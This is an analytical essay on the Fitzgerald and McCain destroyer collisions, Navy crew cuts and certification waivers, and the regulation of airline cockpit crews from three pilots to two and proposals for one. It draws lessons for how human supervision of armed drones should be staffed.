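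### The Fitzgerald, 17 June 2017

The destroyer Fitzgerald left Yokosuka, Japan, on the morning of 16 June. Sailors had to be aboard by 6 a.m. and spent a long day training and loading equipment. At about 11 p.m. the ship headed out to sea, and the captain and the second in command left the bridge, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

By 1 a.m. three merchant ships were approaching from the right, and navigation rules required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of them. The officer of the deck, who was responsible for navigating safely during the watch, mistook the container ship ACX Crystal for another ship that would pass farther away. Standing orders required the officer to call the captain, but the officer did not. In the combat information center, where sailors track nearby vessels, the team did not know about several ships within ten miles.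 One operator had gone to the toilet without arranging a replacement and returned minutes before the collision.

A junior officer then noticed that the Crystal was closer than expected and recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck ordered a right turn to pass behind it, then instead ordered more speed and a hard left turn. The officer relaying these orders froze. A boatswain's mate turned the rudder and pushed the throttles forward about 30 seconds before impact. The Crystal had not changed course in time either, and neither ship had radioed the other. At 1.30 a.m. the Crystal's bow tore a hole about 13 by 17 feet in the Fitzgerald's side. Water poured into a sleeping compartment, and seven sailors died.

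The Fitzgerald was not obviously short of people. It had 315 aboard, according to *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the Navy. Destroyers carried about as many in 2001, when they averaged 290 enlisted sailors plus officers. The Crystal had a crew of 20. The Fitzgerald's watch lacked rest and experience more than it lacked people. The sailors on duty from 10 p.m. had worked all day, and WorkBoat's *NTSB issues safety recommendations in the USS Fitzgerald collision* lists the captain's decision not to add a more experienced officer to the bridge among the board's findings.

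### The John S. McCain, 21 August 2017

Two months later, the destroyer John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn. The second in command and the navigator had recommended calling the special team for confined waters to its stations at 5 a.m. The captain delayed this until 6 a.m. to give the crew more rest and to reduce the risk of someone falling overboard in the dark. To compensate, the captain had been on the bridge since 1.15 a.m.

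According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the helmsman was having trouble controlling the ship's direction and speed together, so the captain ordered the crew to move speed control to a second sailor at the lee helm, a neighbouring console. The crew mistakenly moved the steering as well. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that such a transfer normally required two people to act, but the ship was steering in a backup mode that removed this safeguard. When the helm stopped responding, the helmsman announced that the steering had failed.

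While moving the controls, the crew had also unlinked the throttles for the ship's two propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed set for 20 knots and swung the ship further left, towards the tanker Alnic MC. PassageMaker reproduces the safety board's finding that nobody on the bridge was checking how the sailor at the lee helm carried out orders.

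The steering never failed, but the crew transferred it between control stations four times in the last two minutes before the collision. They regained control about three minutes after the first alarm, too late to avoid the tanker. The ships collided at 5.24 a.m., killing ten sailors and injuring 48.

Three of the people on the bridge, including the one at the lee helm, were on loan from the cruiser Antietam to get time at sea while it was under repair. The Navy listed all three as qualified, two of them from the day they arrived, although nobody had trained them on the differences between the two ships' equipment. From May 2017 the Navy also moved 49 sailors with particular skills on loan between ships based in Japan to cover shortages. Many of the receiving ships could not otherwise have met the requirements to deploy.

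The effect of optimal manning is clearest in the McCain's control console. Between 2003 and 2005, the Navy sought money for a new bridge system that three people could run, expecting to recover the cost through smaller crews. The McCain received a system of this kind shortly before its 2017 collision. By then the Navy had restored the crews, but it was still installing equipment designed for smaller ones, without clear guidance on how a larger team should run it. The system's documents and training still assumed optimal manning. Most sailors interviewed about these consoles considered the touchscreen throttle unusable and used a trackball and buttons instead.

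### How much investigators blamed crew size

| Investigation | Main causes | Weight given to crew size |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Navy's public findings | Breaches of navigation practice on the Fitzgerald; complacency, overconfidence and poor knowledge of the console on the McCain | Not among the stated causes |
| U.S. Navy's wider review | Poor seamanship, teamwork and training, fatigue, and mismanaged risk at headquarters | A source of fatigue and strain, but not a listed cause of either collision |
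| NTSB | Failure to give way on the Fitzgerald; weak Navy oversight of the McCain, leading to poor training and procedures | Absent from both statements of probable cause |
| GAO | Did not investigate the collisions | A possible safety risk, through overwork |

The first two investigators disagree most about the McCain. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) begins with the crew's failings, but adds that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to handle a steering emergency on that console. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the Navy's lack of oversight first and treats the crew's confusion as a contributing factor. The NTSB's ranking is more persuasive, because sailors cannot follow a procedure that nobody has taught them or posted at the console.

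Crew size mattered mainly through its effect on fatigue. The U.S. Navy's wider review judged that fatigue contributed to both collisions. It also found that some ship classes lacked 15 to 20 per cent of the sailors they needed in particular specialities, and that crews still tried to do a full crew's work, often by sleeping less. The McCain did not use a fixed watch schedule that matched sailors' body clocks, and the safety board found that the Navy had no programme to limit fatigue aboard.

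Crew shortages could plausibly have led to longer hours, then to tiredness and mistakes, but nobody measured how much of either crew's fatigue came from the shortages. Ships based in Japan were also busier. Cruisers and destroyers in the fleet spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, a rise of 40 per cent. A full crew on that schedule would have been tired too. The evidence therefore supports calling crew cuts a background cause, particularly for the McCain's console, but not the reason the ships collided.

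### Sailing with expired certificates

There is much stronger evidence that safety rules stopped working while still in force. Navy trainers certify each crew in areas such as seamanship, air defence and anti-submarine warfare after it completes set exercises. For ships based in Japan, these certificates ran on a 24-month cycle, so crews had to keep finding time to train.

The planned schedule set aside no training time for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, according to Pendleton. They had 33 per cent of their time for maintenance and 67 per cent for deployment, while those based in the United States had 26 per cent for training. Crews in Japan practised between other tasks, which Navy staff called "train on the margins". Operational demands also led the Navy to cancel 84 training events.

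In January 2015, 7 per cent of the warfare certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017 the figure was 37 per cent, and more than two-thirds of those had been expired for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates in seamanship and in air and undersea warfare.

Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017) describes how risk assessment mitigation plans let commanders keep ships on patrol after qualifications in critical areas such as navigation and damage control had lapsed. In each plan, the captain described the missing certificate, the danger of operating without it, the steps that would reduce the danger and a date for the overdue training. Headquarters was then supposed to decide whether the ship could sail safely.

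Such lapses were meant to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan had one of these plans. The problem listed was almost always a lack of training time, and the solution was a later training date, which did nothing to reduce the danger of sailing in the meantime. The Navy's reviewers concluded that the process had become an administrative acknowledgement that certificates had expired.

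The people judging the risk also had reason to accept it. One fleet headquarters was responsible both for having ships ready and for sending them on missions, and crews believed their captains could not refuse. Each plan went from a captain under pressure to sail to a headquarters that wanted the ship. Commanders had got used to the arrangement because earlier voyages had ended well. A waiver of the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons at least requires a senior official's request and notice to Congress.

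The destroyer Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certificates and the destroyer McCain lacked six of its ten, according to GAO documents described in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy disputed this, and its review says both ships had passed their certification in navigation. Both accounts may be right if the GAO's list did not include navigation.

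But a ship could pass the navigation test without showing that it could cope with heavy traffic, which weakens the Navy's defence. Assessors used a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They did not test how the bridge and the combat information center worked together to handle nearby ships, which was what failed on the Fitzgerald. In February 2017, four months before the collision, assessors noted communication problems in most of the Fitzgerald's exercises but left the pattern out of their summary.

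Ships could therefore sail without meeting the certification rule, and meeting it did not prove they could do the job. Stricter enforcement would have fixed only the first problem. Similarly, enforcing certification for drone operators would not show that those who certified with four drones can supervise twenty.

### Discipline and reform

The Navy removed both captains and, within days of the second collision, Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the fleet based in Japan. Prosecutors initially charged both captains with negligent homicide. The McCain's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018, and the Navy dropped its case against the Fitzgerald's captain the following year. The Navy punished more senior officers than were punished after the Patriot shootdowns, but they were the people running ships in 2017, not those who had changed the staffing formula in 2002.

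After the collisions, the Navy's review called for cancelling every risk plan until inspectors had checked each ship in Japan. It also called for a sleep policy with limits on hours, watch schedules that fit the body clock, and new qualifications for sailors who moved to unfamiliar equipment. In 2018 the Navy set up a command in Japan to oversee ships' readiness and began checking officers' ship-handling skills, according to its page *Surface Force Readiness Reforms*. By August 2019 it had carried out more than 100 recommendations, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019).

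The separate command is probably the most useful of these changes for the argument about floors. Its staff train and certify ships but do not have to find a ship for the next mission. An equivalent for armed drones would be an office that approves the number of drones per operator and does not answer to the commander who is short of operators.

The Navy found it harder to restore crews than to rewrite rules. An early part of a new workload study, finished by October 2017, indicated that destroyers needed more enlisted sailors even to reach minimum readiness. The Navy's reviewers proposed adding sailors to one ship and comparing it with another. A later GAO review, which used crew data up to fiscal 2020, recommended that the Navy measure fatigue, address its causes, and use required positions when it reports crew sizes. If the Navy counts only funded positions, a ship can look fully staffed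 even when it lacks required positions that were left out of the budget.

The Navy already had a better rule for its submarines. When a submarine receives new tactical systems, its orders list which crew qualifications are no longer valid and set out a plan for earning them again. Surface ships had no equivalent. The McCain's crew received extensive but ambiguous guidance three months before work on the ship's new console began, and had to work out much of the retraining themselves. Under the submarine rule, the change itself cancels the qualifications, so the captain does not have to notice that the crew has become less competent. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable requirement when the number of drones per operator rises.

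### From steering ships to controlling weapons

The collisions provide no evidence about how well anyone judges a target, because steering a ship is a different task from deciding to kill someone. The Fitzgerald's officers needed to know where other vessels were and who had to give way, and the rules of navigation gave a fairly clear answer. It is seldom as clear whether a strike is lawful. More rest and better training would help with both tasks.

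A staffing shortage can be more dangerous at sea because a tired bridge crew cannot pause the traffic around it, whereas an operator with too many strike requests can usually let some lapse. A warship's crew also cooks, repairs engines and stands guard, so cutting 50 sailors removes fewer than 50 people from navigation decisions.

Other differences make budget pressure more dangerous with weapons. Nobody can overlook a collision that wrecks the Navy's own ship and kills its own sailors, and an independent board investigates it. But a mistaken strike kills strangers, and the armed force responsible may never look into it. The Navy tolerated expired certificates for more than two years even though its own ships and sailors were at risk.

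## Airline cockpits from three pilots to two, and proposals for one

The Navy changed its own staffing formula and then sent ships to sea with smaller crews. Airlines cannot cut cockpit crews on their own in this way. Regulators consider workload and set the minimum crew for each type of airliner before it carries passengers. From the 1960s, manufacturers and airlines used that process to cut the standard crew from three to two. Their attempts to cut it to one have so far stalled.

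### How US regulators set a minimum crew

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1523 Minimum flight crew* (2014) requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", based on each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The Code's *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011) lists six kinds of work that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must consider: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and other systems, and making command decisions.

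In 1948, after a series of accidents to four-engined airliners, US regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). Weight is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how busy a crew will be. In April 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with the workload criteria for newer aircraft.

A separate operating rule, section 121.385, requires at least two pilots on any large aircraft a domestic airline flies, however light their workload. The workload rule therefore lets crews shrink as machines take over the work, but only to two. A manufacturer that proved one pilot could handle the work would still need the FAA to change the operating rule.

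The workload rule sets no numerical limit. The FAA's *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes one method that divides the time a crew's tasks take by the time available, but states that no absolute standard exists for judging the result. Evaluators therefore compare the new cockpit with one already proven in service. Pilots fly the new aircraft on realistic routes, with bad weather, busy airspace, long working days and equipment failures, and give coarse ratings of their workload. The tests also include one pilot becoming incapacitated. The evaluation team must agree that properly trained pilots can do all the work.

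The guidance also covers crew reductions on already approved aircraft, a case that Directive 3000.09 leaves out for its own systems. It treats a smaller crew as a change that needs its own evidence and calls for a workload assessment of every phase of flight. The approved flight manual states the minimum crew, so an airline that is short of pilots cannot lower it with a staffing order.

### The end of the flight engineer

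Flight engineers managed engine power, monitored fuel consumption and, early on, also repaired aircraft at remote airfields. Manufacturers gradually redesigned cockpits to eliminate most of this work. On the DC-9, Douglas put every flight control within reach of either pilot and every indicator within view, and simplified the systems behind them. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

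Going from three people to two cuts an airline's cockpit staff by a third on every flight. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, fought the change one airline at a time. In 1970 arbitrators kept a third person on United's 737s, although the FAA had approved the aircraft for two. They thought two should ultimately be enough, but that a third would make flying safer while the aircraft was new. The next year another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly its 737s with two because it flew in light traffic and fair weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two, and a presidential board settled the dispute in the company's favour two years later.

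In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. ALPA objected strongly, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general to review the decision within 120 days.

### What the 1981 task force found

For the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981), McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf held ten days of public hearings, rode in the cockpits of dozens of flights and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the outcome. The existing studies were little help because Boeing's found that two-person crews were safer, while others cited by the unions found the opposite.

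So the task force built its own database of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Federal investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
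| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews have the lower rate in every row except the last, where three-person crews do better by almost 40 per cent. The exception comes from flight length. Dividing the first row by the third gives an average flight of about 56 minutes for two-person crews and 1 hour 49 minutes for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so longer flights look safer per hour. McLucas and colleagues therefore preferred the rate per departure, which is reasonable but happens to favour the smaller crew.

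Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. The 737 offered a better comparison because some airlines flew it with a crew of two and others with a crew of three, but there was no significant difference between them.

The unions' best evidence came from a confidential system through which pilots reported their own mistakes. Two-person crews seem to have strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near-collisions that they had time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave this evidence limited weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified, and because the accident record did not show the same pattern.

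The task force also examined how the FAA had tested the DC-9-80. The flight tests took more than 1,000 hours, and FAA staff took part in 40 per cent of them. In one set of tests, crews flew typical airline routes for three days in a row, by day and night, on longer schedules than most airlines used. Cameras recorded them as they dealt with failures and a simulated pilot collapse. ALPA complained that the tests did not measure mental workload and used test pilots, not ordinary airline pilots. It wanted crews of two and three to fly the same missions in a simulator. The task force accepted some of these criticisms and recommended using airline pilots in future tests. It rejected the simulator comparison because differences in training and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size.

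In July 1981 the task force concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, that the FAA had been right to approve it, and that adding a third person would not be justified on safety grounds. It judged that the next generation of airliners might also be able to fly with two, including large ones on long routes if relief crews were aboard. Two-person crews had made over 19 million departures in more than 14 years, and their record was statistically indistinguishable from that of three-person crews.

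Two-pilot cockpits have since become standard, and airline accidents are now far rarer than in the 1970s. Better engines, collision-avoidance systems and training explain much of the improvement, so the record does not prove that two pilots are safer than three. But if the third person had been essential, the change should have led to more crashes. ALPA, the union that wanted three people in 1981, now calls at least two well-rested pilots "an airliner's strongest safety asset" in *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*.

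One reason to treat the two cuts differently is that a crew of two still has somebody to check each decision and take over in an emergency. The FAA guidance counts 51 cases between January 1980 and July 1989 in which a pilot on a scheduled airliner became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Over the same period, private flights and small commercial operators had 294 cases that led to 212 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These figures show the value of a second pilot, though they exaggerate the danger to a modern jet because the single-pilot aircraft were mostly smaller and less automated than an airliner. The union's position is a weaker reason, because the union may defend whatever crew size it has. The 1981 report gives this some support, as it found that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

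### One pilot in the cruise

The current proposals would first leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Flying with one pilot from gate to gate would come later, if at all.

Manufacturers are the main supporters of single-pilot flying. Fortune (2022) reported that their international council was urging the UN's aviation body, ICAO, to plan for flights with one pilot at the controls during non-critical periods. Airbus said it was studying whether two pilots could replace crews of three on long-haul flights. China Eastern Airlines was looking at single-pilot flight, and one of its pilots had co-written research on automating take-off and landing tasks or completing them with help from the ground. According to Reuters'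 *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault proposed to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that one pilot could be alone at the controls during cruise. They offered limits, such as not leaving a pilot alone who had a medical condition or too little experience.

The proposal is less radical than it sounds. European rules already let a tired pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, leaving the other effectively alone, and a pilot is alone whenever the other goes to the toilet. Pilots also have very little to do while cruising on autopilot.

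On long flights that now carry three pilots so that they can take turns resting, the new arrangement could reduce the crew to two, but only if regulators also let pilots stay on duty longer. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) found no sign that regulators would allow this. It reviewed an airline's costs category by category and found none that would clearly fall. Airlines would have to pay for new training, and somebody would have to pay for equipment to detect a pilot who had collapsed.

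### The European safety study

EASA said it would allow the change only if it was at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and it commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether it was. They reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots and interviewed manufacturers. They also ran two experiments, one in an Airbus A320 simulator on sleep, fatigue and boredom, and one in an A350 simulator on normal flight and equipment failures. Under the plan they tested, one pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

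Rutten and colleagues found several problems.

In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was in charge alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The resting pilot may be no help at first either, since earlier research found that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiments, many pilots struggled to follow a procedure that required them to stay out of decisions until a fixed recovery time had passed.

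With the second pilot away, nobody checked the remaining pilot's decisions. In one A350 scenario, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable steps, but the researchers found nothing that could replace a colleague's check on every decision.

If a lone pilot collapsed, the aircraft's systems might not detect it quickly enough. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly impaired. No instrument the researchers examined could reliably do this as quickly. A flight attendant who checked every 15 minutes would find an unconscious pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, and might miss a confused one.

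Even toilet breaks are a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them and the solo period lasts two and a half hours.

Other results were less damaging to the proposal. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a solo period, though by then the resting pilot was awake and in the cockpit. The experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one.

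Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which is a weaker claim than saying one pilot is unsafe. The researchers could not count manufacturers' planned systems in the proposal's favour because they had not been given the details. EASA accepted the conclusion but noted that the study was based on today's cockpits. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness, and to prove it in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot.

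### The position in 2026

The cruise proposal has been delayed by several years. In early 2023 EASA was considering limited solo flying as early as 2027. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* later gave the end of the decade as the date for a decision. After the study, the agency made the question part of its work on the smart cockpit, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay at the research stage for some years. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the workload criteria in June 2026.

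In The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*, Airbus argues that new technology would help crews organise their time on the flight deck better, while European pilots call the plan "a gamble with safety". The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, used the European study in a paper to ICAO's 42nd Assembly and doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents workers including cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff, has joined the pilots' campaign. It calls smaller cockpit crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*.

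In the US, a NASA and FAA study compared three crew arrangements to measure what human pilots contribute. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the study's long-term aims included automation that might eventually allow smaller crews, so it was not designed to defend keeping a second pilot. According to ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*, pilots flying alone in the study made more errors, dropped tasks and used checklists less, especially in bad weather or an emergency. ALPA is an interested party, but the result is consistent with the European one.

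### Why two pilots became a floor

Researchers found no clear evidence in 1981 that two-pilot crews would crash more often than three-pilot crews, or in 2025 that a single pilot would crash more often than two. Regulators accepted the first reduction but not the second, mainly because there was more evidence that the first was safe.

If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To be that confident of no more than one fatal accident in five million flights (a target invented for illustration), a regulator would need about 15 million flights without one. Two-person jet crews had made more departures than that by 1981, although they had some accidents. Solo cruising has no comparable record, and its supporters cannot build one until regulators allow such flights. They therefore have to show that machines can do each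 part of the second pilot's job, which they have not yet done.

That burden of proof matters more than the precision of the standard. The FAA sets no workload limit in minutes or percentages, but a manufacturer still has to test real crews in a real cockpit and satisfy people outside the company. If the evidence is missing, the crew size doesn't change. Under the Navy's 2002 formula, by contrast, officials could adopt the new figures without a study, and auditors had to argue for the old ones.

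The regulator is also separate from the companies that would save money, and its rule applies to all of them, so an airline that keeps two pilots does not lose business to a rival flying with one. Independent boards publish accident reports that unions, manufacturers and academics can reanalyse. The task force depended on those reports, though it complained that they described what had happened but not why, and that none had considered whether crew size contributed.

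Organised pilots forced a public debate about crew size. They were probably wrong that a third crew member was needed, and at United their union was strong enough to keep one in the 737 for more than a decade after the FAA had approved the aircraft for two. But McLucas and colleagues credited ALPA with a public service for raising safety concerns, and its objections led to recommendations for better tests.

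Everyone in the dispute also had a reason to fear a crash. The task force pointed out that airline executives and their families fly as passengers. The people who set staffing levels for armed drones, by contrast, are unlikely to be in danger from them.

### What armed forces have

| What protected the second pilot | Nearest equivalent in the US armed forces |
|---|---|
| Outside regulator | None for weapons. Pentagon officials approve the Pentagon's own systems, though Congress can step in |
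| Standard that names workload | None in weapons law. Human-systems specialists measure workload but can only advise |
| Burden of proof on whoever wants fewer people | Partly present in the senior review of autonomous weapons, but absent when a staffing order raises the number of drones per operator |
| Public accident reports | Occasional. The military released its findings on the Kunduz hospital but, months later, not those on the Minab school |
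| Organised staff | US law bars service members from joining a union that would bargain for them. Commanders can object in private |

The military could copy some of these features cheaply. It could require that new targeting software be shown to work with a full crew before anyone removes an operator, as EASA wants for the smart cockpit. It could ask investigators to record how many drones an operator was supervising at the time of a mistaken strike. A confidential reporting system like the pilots' would let operators report that they were approving targets too fast to judge them.

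Armies would find other features of airline regulation harder to copy because they face an enemy. EASA can delay a decision until the end of the decade, and the worst result is that airlines keep paying for pilots they might not need. An army that waits may lose soldiers to an opponent already using drones, and no regulator binds both sides. Tests are also less reliable in war because an enemy can deliberately create conditions that nobody tested, whereas the FAA can choose test routes that represent the weather and traffic a crew will meet.

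Armed forces have a sound reason to keep operator workloads secret. If an opponent learned that one operator handled twenty drones and needed a minute for each request, it could send out decoys to produce more requests than the operator could judge. Airlines face no such opponent, so regulators can publish minimum crew sizes.

But the military has to keep only the planned ratio secret. A separate office, like the one the Navy set up after its collisions, could have cleared staff check the ratio and report the result to Congress. The Government Accountability Office already audits classified programmes. Checking the ratio after it has been approved is harder. Airlines know how many flights they make and almost always know when one has crashed, so a mistake about crew size would eventually show up in the accident rate. A military that does not investigate most reports of civilian deaths has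 no comparable rate to check, even in secret.
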